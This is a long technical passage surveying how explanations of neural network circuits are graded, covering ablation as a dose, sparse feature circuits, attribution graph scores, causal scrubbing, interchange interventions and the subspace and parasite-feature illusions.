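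### Is ablation a dose?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that compensate for an ablated component were already counteracting it. On their account, ablation releases these parts rather than switching them on.

Their main experiments use pairs of statements, one true and one false, and ask a model for a verdict. In each of four models, one or two neurons carry about half the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this core, the researchers set its activation anywhere along a scale λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between its values for the true and false statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much a later part r supports the correct verdict:

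E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A part with negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 0.2 and γ is −1, the part contributes −0.8 in the intact network and +0.2 when the core's signal is gone. Someone who compared only those two conditions would think the part had switched from hindering to helping, although its contribution is the same linear function of λ in both.

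Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute some of the noise to setting activations to zero or to an average, which gives a different dose on each prompt and so changes the compensation.

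The evidence for a gradual response is good, at least for this true-or-false task, and it counts against a threshold at which backups switch on. It does not rule out dormant backups, because a part's contribution can vary linearly with λ and still be zero at λ = 1. Such a part contributes nothing in the intact network but helps as soon as the core weakens, which matches McDougall and colleagues' description of the backup heads. The dispute changes little about what a grader should expect a circuit to include, since a complete circuit needs the part under either account. It does affect how the part should be described, because "takes over when the name movers fail" and "always opposes the name movers" are different claims.

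### Circuits made of learned features

Attention heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers now build circuits from learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The sum is never exact, and the remainder is the error term:

activation = features + error

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat both features and error terms as possible parts of a circuit. They studied how two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They measure faithfulness with the normalised score. To measure completeness, they ablate only the circuit and compute the same score for the rest of the model, which would ideally be 0.

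Feature circuits accounted for most of the behaviour with about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 to account for half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the behaviour, whereas doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The advantage over neurons is open to dispute, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neuron circuits can be small too.

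This version of completeness takes much less computation to test than Wang and colleagues' because it tests only one subset, the whole circuit, but it is also much weaker. For example, an early component A might pass a signal to B, which has a backup that also depends on A. A circuit of A and B omits the backup, but ablating both A and B destroys the behaviour, so the circuit gets a perfect score of 0. Ablating B alone would have revealed the omission. A circuit containing only A would also score 0. The score measures whether the circuit is necessary, and it is weak evidence of completeness unless the circuit is also faithful.

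The faithfulness figures are also incomplete. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The circuits could also include uninterpretable error terms, and removing those in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuits that the researchers annotated by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, were smaller than the ones that did well, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21.

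### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Anthropic's attribution graphs are graded partly on their error terms. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a set of features to imitate a model's MLP layers. When these features replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features got wrong as error nodes, and they fix the attention patterns at the values the model used on that prompt. The result matches the model's output exactly. Faithfulness is therefore 100% by construction, as it would be if the explanation were the whole network, so the grade has to depend on how much the error nodes contribute to the output.

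The graph connects the prompt's tokens to the output through features, with each connection weighted by its share of the input to the next node. Error nodes feed into the graph but have no inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives compact definitions of the two scores:

- Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.
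- Replacement is the fraction of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the tokens through features alone.

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors compound along a path. If a path has three steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each step, the completeness score is 0.90 but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

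On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. An older kind of feature, trained separately for each layer, had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. The full graphs are too large for people to read, so the researchers prune them and count the pruned nodes as errors. On another prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Scores from different prompts may not be comparable, since *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with conversation length, though its experiments did not establish why.

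An explanation can score highly and still leave out an important part of the mechanism. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. An attribution graph treats the attention pattern as given, so it shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", not how the head found it. The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, has features for being unable to answer, and it answers questions about familiar people partly because other features suppress them.

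The scores also don't cover the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left these ungraded because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features, partly fills this gap with versions of both scores that count only the features a user has grouped (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, 2025).

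Both scores are also calculated from the graph, so they cannot show whether the original model works the same way. To check that, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the model and its feature-based substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but they diverged considerably over the following layers.

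## Causal scrubbing: swapping everything the hypothesis calls equivalent

Running a circuit on its own can show that it contains the right parts, but not that each part represents what the explanation says it does. For example, if the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit signal only where the repeated name first occurred, their output on the John-and-Mary prompt should be interchangeable with their output on a prompt about Anna and Tom, provided the repeated name is in the same place. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes every such swap that an explanation permits and checks whether the behaviour persists.

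Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in 2022. The faithfulness test changes only what lies outside the circuit, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network.

### The hypothesis format

Causal scrubbing needs a more formal explanation than a list of heads or a paragraph of text. A hypothesis has three parts:

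- **G** is the network's computational graph. Its nodes are computations, such as attention heads, and its edges show which outputs feed into which computations. Researchers may redraw the graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still gives the same result on every input in the dataset.
- **I** is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand.
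- **c** is the correspondence, which assigns each node of I to a different node of G. If two nodes are connected in I, their counterparts in G must be connected too.

Any part of G without a counterpart in I counts as unimportant. Redwood usually also includes the correct labels and the loss in the graph, so the behaviour to explain is the network's low loss on a particular dataset.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the longer write-up of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, illustrates the format with a network that receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. In the example hypothesis, node A tests whether the first number exceeds 3, node B tests whether the second does, and node D combines the results to check whether at least one of those two numbers does. Node C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis both C and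 the third number are unimportant.

The correspondence matches A with "first number exceeds 3" without specifying how A's activation encodes the answer. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the weaker claim that if two inputs give the same answer at a node of I, swapping the activations of its counterpart in G should make no difference. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

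### The algorithm

The algorithm makes two kinds of swap. A matched swap replaces an activation with one from an input that agrees on the relevant feature. For example, the first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one of these inputs can replace its activation on the other. A free swap replaces anything the hypothesis treats as unimportant with its value from any input. This applies to all of C and to the second and third numbers as they enter A.

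The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its label for scoring.
2. Find the nodes that feed into the output.
3. For each one that the interpretation includes, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on that node's feature.
4. For all the others, draw a single random input and use their activations on it.
5. Move to each node from step 3, treat its new input as the reference, and repeat the process for the nodes that feed into it. Continue until you reach the network's inputs.
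6. Run the network forward on this mixture of inputs and score the output against the label from step 1.
7. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the scores.

In the example, suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7) and its label is "true". At least one of its first two numbers exceeds 3, so the algorithm draws another input with that property for D, say (1, 9, 2). This becomes the reference for the nodes that feed into D:

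- For A, the first number in (1, 9, 2) does not exceed 3, so the algorithm draws another input like that, say (2, 7, 8). Only the 2 matters to A. The other two numbers come from a random input, (4, 4, 0), so A runs on (2, 4, 0).
- For B, the second number does exceed 3. The algorithm draws (0, 5, 1), keeps the 5 and takes the rest from a random input, (9, 1, 3). B runs on (9, 5, 3).
- C runs on a random input, (6, 3, 9).

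D then receives "no" from A and "yes" from B. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs "true", even though none of its activations came from (5, 6, 7). If D depended on C, the random value would sometimes change the output, and the average loss would rise.

Chan and colleagues call a hypothesis an "intervention blacklist" because the algorithm may make any swap the hypothesis does not rule out. A more specific hypothesis rules out fewer swaps, so the test is harder to pass.

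### Loss recovered

The usual score compares the loss after scrubbing with the loss of the intact network and that of a random baseline:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

For a yes-or-no task, the loss on an input is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. Giving both answers a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. If the intact network's loss is 0.01 and the scrubbed network's is 0.10, then

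(0.69 − 0.10) / (0.69 − 0.01) = 0.59 / 0.68 = 87%

The formula works like the normalised faithfulness score. Both can go above 100% or below zero, and both can give a perfect score to an explanation that includes everything. If the interpretation is a copy of the network, causal scrubbing permits almost no swaps, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything.

### Results on a parenthesis checker

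Redwood Research first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The team had already worked out an explanation by other means. They divided it into three claims, which they report testing in combination.

Claim 1 is that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Claim 2 is that the first two heads get their information from an earlier head, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses, and from the embedding of the first parenthesis, which encodes whether it is opening or closing. Claim 3 is that the depth-checking head relies on a separate depth test at every position in the string.

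| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The combined hypothesis allows so many swaps that a single run can combine as many as 51 different inputs, 42 of them feeding the depth-checking head alone. That head detects a failure anywhere in the string, so if one of those inputs carries a sign of imbalance that the hypothesis doesn't account for, the head can wrongly reject a balanced string. A small error in describing the depth test can therefore have a large effect on the score.

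Redwood's conclusion was that the explanation was reasonable but incomplete, either because it missed some paths or because it described some features imprecisely.

### Results on induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a language model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already occurred once, then at the second "urs" the head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

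The simple account of how this works has two steps. A previous token head in the first layer marks "ley" with the information that "urs" came before it. The induction head in the second layer then searches for a position marked with the current token, and copies the token it finds there. This implies that the induction head's query and value depend only on the tokens themselves, and its key only on the previous token head. (The value is what a head copies from the positions it attends to.)

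Redwood tested this account on a two-layer model with no MLPs, using text in which induction is often helpful. The scores in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* show how each revision affected the three inputs, first scrubbed separately and then together:

| Version of the hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what all first-layer heads typically copy from the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
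| Lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simpler description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision adds to the hypothesis that first-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way that the induction head can learn to use. The second allows for the induction head matching a longer sequence, such as "D" followed by "urs" instead of "urs" alone.

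The third revision concerns three heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous token head intact raised the score to 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific about what they do. In the first layer, attending to another copy of a token has much the same effect as attending to the token itself, so the researchers then described the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and scrubbed whatever this description left out. The score fell to 86%, but they preferred this version because it is more specific.

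These experiments mainly tested which paths carry information, using free swaps. They did not assign a human-readable feature to each node and make matched swaps, so the 86% supports a detailed account of how the components are connected more than an account of the algorithm they carry out.

The table also shows how errors accumulate. In every row, the combined score is within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, the product is 36% (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90) and the measured score was 35%. The method doesn't guarantee this pattern, but if it held more widely, five claims that each scored 90% alone would score only 59% together. A low combined score can therefore come from one badly wrong claim or several slightly wrong ones, and testing the claims separately helps tell which.

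### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the first and second numbers were equal in every input, "first number exceeds 3" and "second number exceeds 3" would permit the same matched swaps, so a hypothesis that named the wrong one would get the same score. A strong but imperfect correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. An early hypothesis about the parenthesis checker left out the check for an opening parenthesis at the start and still recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but a researcher could not have told from the 88% alone that this check was missing.

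The test also doesn't check how a node computes its feature. A hypothesis that one block of a network sorts a list can pass no matter which sorting method the block uses, because the swaps depend only on the result. To test the method, a researcher has to break the block into smaller nodes and make a claim about each.

Inhibitory parts create a different problem. Redwood Research's example is the IOI circuit's negative name movers, which work against the right answer. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the logit difference, an inhibitory part subtracts 2, and a third part adds 2, for a total of 5. If a hypothesis includes only the first part, causal scrubbing resamples the other two on random inputs. If their contributions then average out to zero, the scrubbed network also has a logit difference of about 5. The hypothesis gets a perfect score despite omitting two parts that affect the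 answer, because their effects cancel out.

Swaps can also improve a network by reducing harmful noise. Suppose two terms in a sum carry the same noise, each with a variance of 1. Their sum has a variance of 4 because their errors are identical. If the algorithm draws the terms from separate inputs, their errors partly cancel and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed network may then perform better than it should.

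For the parenthesis checker, one version of the hypothesis about the depth-checking head recovered 77% of the loss. A more specific version, which sampled several terms in the head's input separately, recovered 84%. More specific hypotheses normally score lower, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was an artefact of the separate sampling.

The dataset also limits what the test can check. A matched swap requires another input with exactly the same value of the feature, and for a rare combination there may be none. In Redwood's example, a text has a particular first name at three specified positions and a particular surname at three others, and it may be the only such text in the dataset. Continuous features raise a similar difficulty, because the algorithm doesn't swap activations between inputs whose values are nearly but not exactly equal.

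### The adversarial repair

Redwood treats an explanation as a defeasible argument, one that further evidence can overturn, and proposes adding an adversary to look for that evidence. The adversary may make the hypothesis more specific in any way that changes the scrubbed network's behaviour. If the original hypothesis included everything that matters, no such addition should change that behaviour much.

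In the example with contributions of 5, −2 and 2, the adversary would add the inhibitory part. The scrubbed logit difference would fall from 5 to 3, showing that the explanation was incomplete, and the researcher would have to find the missing helpful part to bring it back to 5. In the parenthesis example, the adversary could insist that the terms be sampled together, which would return the score to 77%.

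Letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis works well against errors that cancel, but it can't separate perfectly correlated features, because descriptions based on either feature permit the same swaps however much detail is added. The adversary may want to divide the network's computation into different pieces from those in the original hypothesis, and the Redwood team had no general way to combine two incompatible divisions into one graph. The additions could also make the final explanation too complicated for a person to follow.

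### Computational cost

The algorithm can give a node a different input for each path from it to the output. In effect, it unrolls the network into a tree, with a separate copy of the input at the end of every branch. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls this treeification and describes the method as impractical even for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths grows exponentially.

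GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a signal can go through or bypass each one. That makes 2²⁴ paths, or nearly 17 million, even without dividing the attention layers into heads. A hypothesis that includes only a few paths takes much less computation to test, because the algorithm does not trace unimportant nodes any further back.

ACDC, the automated search method in that paper, avoids most of the computation by testing only whether an edge matters, not what information it carries. It can therefore find a candidate circuit for causal scrubbing to test in more detail, but it cannot check a claim that a node represents a particular feature.

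### Scoring by loss or by matching the network

Loss recovered measures how well the scrubbed network does the task, not how closely it matches the original network. If the original network makes mistakes, a scrubbed network that avoids some of them can do better on the task while matching the original less closely.

Suppose a network should output x + s, where s is 0 or 10 with equal probability, but its answer is always 10 too high. To test the false hypothesis that s is unimportant, the algorithm replaces s at random. Half of the answers stay 10 too high, a quarter become 20 too high, and a quarter become correct. The average error is still 10, so by this measure the hypothesis recovers all of the network's performance. But half of the answers have changed by 10, so comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones would show that the network uses s.

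Critics of loss recovered therefore suggest measuring this match directly, which also avoids the need for labels. The Redwood team preferred average loss because a full match would require explaining the network's noise as well as its useful behaviour. Even a randomly initialised network's outputs vary from input to input, and there may be nothing interesting to explain about them. The team also pointed out that matching outputs would not solve the problem of cancelling parts. In the earlier example, the intact and scrubbed networks already matched, with a logit difference of 5 each.

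That reply shows that matching outputs isn't sufficient. But an explanation should cover the network's mistakes as well as its successes, so loss isn't the better measure for grading it. Loss is appropriate when the goal is specifically to explain why the network performs well. In that case, scoring each input separately would reveal errors that cancel out in the average.

### What a middling percentage means

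A percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on what counts as 0%, and the Redwood experiments used different baselines. For induction heads, the baseline was the same model with the induction heads' outputs taken from unrelated text. Its loss was 0.213, and the intact model's was 0.160. The 35% score is therefore a share of only the 0.053 that the induction heads themselves contributed.

For the parenthesis checker, the baseline was the network's loss after randomly shuffling the labels. The network is extremely confident, so wrong labels produce a high loss of 4.30, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network. On this scale, recovering 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.22. But 26% of the strings are balanced, and a predictor that gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced has a loss of about 0.57. It would recover 87% of the loss, more than the full hypothesis does.

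The hypothesis still has some value, since the scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The network's loss is high mainly because it is very confident when it is wrong, and the researchers expected it to beat the constant predictor if its confidence were recalibrated. But the comparison of losses shows that 72% cannot mean "72% explained" in any ordinary sense.

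Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, came to a similar view a few months after its release. In a comment on the Redwood Research post, he said his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to consider an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. With a much lower score, he could not tell whether the explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful.

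Shlegeris later called causal scrubbing by far the most reasonable metric available, and argued that its main contribution was negative. In his view, explanations score badly because they really are unimpressive, and the results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He now prefers to judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote several of the circuit studies already discussed, welcomed the method when it came out but worried that it might set too high a standard for a legitimate circuit. The induction results give some support to both views. The simple account was substantially incomplete, and the test helped researchers find specific things the account had missed. But the combined score of 35% makes the account look worse than the separate scores do, and every revision kept its basic idea of matching the current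 token and copying what followed.

The scores are more informative for comparing hypotheses about the same behaviour, with the same data and baseline, than as absolute grades. Even then, the hypothesis with the higher score is clearly better only if it is at least as specific as the other. For this reason, the researchers chose an account of induction that scored 86% over one that scored 91%.

### Uses since 2024

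In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still named causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit causally. Published uses of causal scrubbing's full recursive algorithm are much rarer than this suggests. Shlegeris attributes the lack of follow-up partly to the work of implementing the algorithm and partly to researchers' weak incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad.

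The method has done better on small models trained for a single task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model receives the connections of a 16-node tree, a starting point and a goal, and produces the entire correct path between the two points 99.7% of the time.

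The hypothesis is that the model works backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer after the first. The head in layer 3, for example, should output the node two steps above the goal. Its output should therefore be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position, however much they differ elsewhere. Testing this is a matched swap with a precisely stated feature. The test is still easier to pass than the full causal scrubbing algorithm, because each head's replacement output comes from a run on one other tree, without further swaps upstream.

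When the goal was at most five steps away, Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100% of the model's performance. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the heads in the first four layers well, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model confidently wrong. Those two heads must do something else when the goal is too far to reach by climbing one level per layer.

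## Interchange interventions: testing whether an internal variable has its stated effects

An interchange intervention copies a different value of a variable into the network and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, only makes swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged.

The theory behind the test, causal abstraction, treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models of the same task. In each, the inputs determine some intermediate values, which determine the output. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the network's activations.

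### The procedure

Take an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. It adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and carries a one to the tens if the ones come to more than 9. The variable to test is the carry, which is either 1 or 0, and the explanation has to state where the network stores it. The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as 27 + 64. The answer is 91 and the carry is 1.
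2. Choose a source input, such as 18 + 11. The answer is 29 and the carry is 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with the carry from the source. The ones digit is still 1, and the tens digit is now 2 + 6 = 8, so the algorithm's answer is 81.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations at the proposed location with those from the source run.
5. Count a match if the network also answers 81.
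6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The grade is the share of matches:

interchange accuracy = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

A network that adds well would almost never give 81, a wrong answer, for 27 + 64 without the intervention. Causal scrubbing would instead replace the carry with one from another sum that also carries, such as 38 + 25, and test whether the answer stays 91. The answer would also stay 91 if that single swap were made at a location with no effect on addition. Interchange interventions give stronger evidence about what one variable does, but they don't change the rest of the network, so they can't show that the explanation includes everything the network uses.

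Pairs of sums with the same carry are much easier than the others, because the algorithm predicts no change for them. If the ones digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, and two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time. A location with no effect at all would therefore have an interchange accuracy of about 50%. A score of 60% would be poor, and accuracy on pairs with different carries is worth reporting separately.

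### Learning where the network stores a variable

A variable in a network often corresponds to a direction in activation space, a weighted combination of many neurons, and rarely to a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and co-workers introduced in 2023, looks for such directions automatically.

The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. DAS then learns a rotation of the layer's activations. It rotates the activations from the base and source runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run. For a single direction v, this amounts to

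new activation = base activation + (p_source − p_base) · v

where p is how far an activation extends along v. Training adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's predicted answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on pairs that were not in the training data.

DAS learns the rotation, which is an alignment map, by searching a continuous range of locations for the one that scores best on the same kind of test that later grades it. A high score could therefore mean that the network uses the variable, or only that the search found a way to control the output. When a person instead names a location in advance, they can easily be wrong, but the test will show the mistake.

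### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. It allows any reversible function of a layer's activations, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the definition far too permissive. With no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

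- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The second almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a network's final layer may be unable to make some outputs the most probable, but this seems rare in practice.

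Roughly, the theorem holds because a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. If each input produces unique activations, the map can identify which values came from the base and which from the source, look up the algorithm's answer, and supply activations that produce it. The map then does the computation that the network is supposed to do under the explanation.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small reversible neural networks. For the IOI task, their algorithm had one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models because it assumes a network that solves the task.

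The theorem shows only that a map exists, not that training will find it. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of numbers, one of the algorithms stayed at about 50% interchange accuracy even with a non-linear map. More importantly, interchange accuracy was low when the IOI test used names that had not appeared in training, so the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

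Restricting the map to linear functions helps too. In the 410-million-parameter model, the interchange accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task, while the most complex maps scored nearly 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively encouraging but could not justify it formally. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map will miss it, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow.

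### The subspace illusion

A linear map that works on new names can still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that copying a value along a single direction can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't use that direction. The effect needs two ingredients:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on anything later in the network.
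- A dormant direction would affect the output if it changed, but it has about the same value on every normal input.

Patching either the disconnected or the dormant direction alone has no effect, because later layers ignore the first and the second has the same value on both inputs. But patching along a direction halfway between them can change the output, because the difference in the disconnected part also moves the dormant part.

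Their toy network has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. Now take a base of 3 and a source of 5:

- The base activations are (3, 0, 3) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5).
- Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (4, 1, 3).
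- The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the input.

The patch never touched the third unit, which is the only one that carries the number in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the activations inside the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task according to Wang and colleagues. They also searched the residual stream just after that layer, which has to carry the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Their score was the percentage fall in the logit difference after patching, so a score above 100% means that the other name had the higher logit on average.

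| What they patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three interventions have similar effects, as they should if the direction stores the variable. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original answer. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

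The test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts. Testing on new names exposed the overfitted non-linear maps but not this direction, because its disconnected part also separates the two name orders on new prompts. Interchange accuracy distinguished the two directions more clearly, since the MLP direction flipped the network's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. But a strict accuracy score would also reject a component that really supplies half of a signal. And in a separate experiment on factual recall, illusory directions did change the model's answer, for example from Paris to Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower.

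Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts of a circuit. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal activations but writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected from its output. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where a signal is less likely to bypass the patch, and checking any direction it finds by other means, such as identifying which components write to it.

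### Is the illusion really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. A network may store a variable along a direction that later layers read only in part. Patching the whole direction then also changes the part that has no effect, but that doesn't make the explanation wrong. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

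Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that we can describe the same MLP as containing two directions that both carry the variable but normally cancel out. Patching one of them would then stop the cancellation and reveal a real effect. In their toy network, rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one, so which description we choose depends on which units we treat as meaningful. They consider exact cancellation unlikely, particularly in every MLP along the path.

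The reply argues convincingly that a direction shouldn't be rejected merely because part of it is disconnected. It is less convincing about the direction in the layer 8 MLP, where patching the whole layer has the opposite effect and random weights work even better than the trained ones. Anyone defending that direction would have to explain why a network needs a variable whose total contribution is close to zero.

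### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, generalised the illusion and avoided the argument about disconnected directions. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and they test a deliberately absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural:

- "The man next to the counter" should lead to "is".
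- "The woman next to the counter" should lead to "are".

No competent model of English works this way. But suppose the model has one direction that separates men from women, and another that makes the next verb singular or plural when activations are shifted along it. An alignment map can link the two. Copying the value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes "are" more likely, as the absurd algorithm predicts. The researchers call this a parasite feature because it combines unrelated parts of the model.

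Unlike a dormant direction, the direction that controls the verb may be active in normal use, and the direction that separates the inputs may have a real role elsewhere in the model. Their theorem gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can make such a feature pass the test:

1. There is a steering direction, so pushing the activations far enough one way produces one output and pushing them far enough the other way produces the alternative.
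2. There is a discriminative direction, along which the two kinds of input form separate groups with a gap between them.
3. The separation is sufficient. Each group must be compact enough that a swap within it doesn't change the output, while a swap between groups moves the activations across the steering threshold. The two directions also can't lie along the same line.

A rotation makes the trick harder because it can't amplify a difference. Suppose gender is −1 for men and +1 for women, and the map uses a direction halfway between gender and verb number. If the two sentences have the same verb-number value, the gender difference of 2 shifts that value by only 1 towards the other verb form. A general linear map can make the shift as large as necessary. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions.

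Their experiments added a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which allowed slightly more freedom than a rotation alone. This was enough to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that copying from a sentence about food into one about entertainment made "negative" more likely even though both sentences were positive. The training and test words did not overlap, which again shows that new inputs don't reliably expose the problem.

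#### The carry result

The carry in two-digit addition is a harder case because a researcher might propose it, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes it as a plausible variable. Rotations cannot align it with Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map can. With that map, copying a carry of 0 into 27 + 64 makes the model answer 81 instead of 91. A researcher who looked only at interchange accuracy would conclude that the map had found where the model stores the carry.

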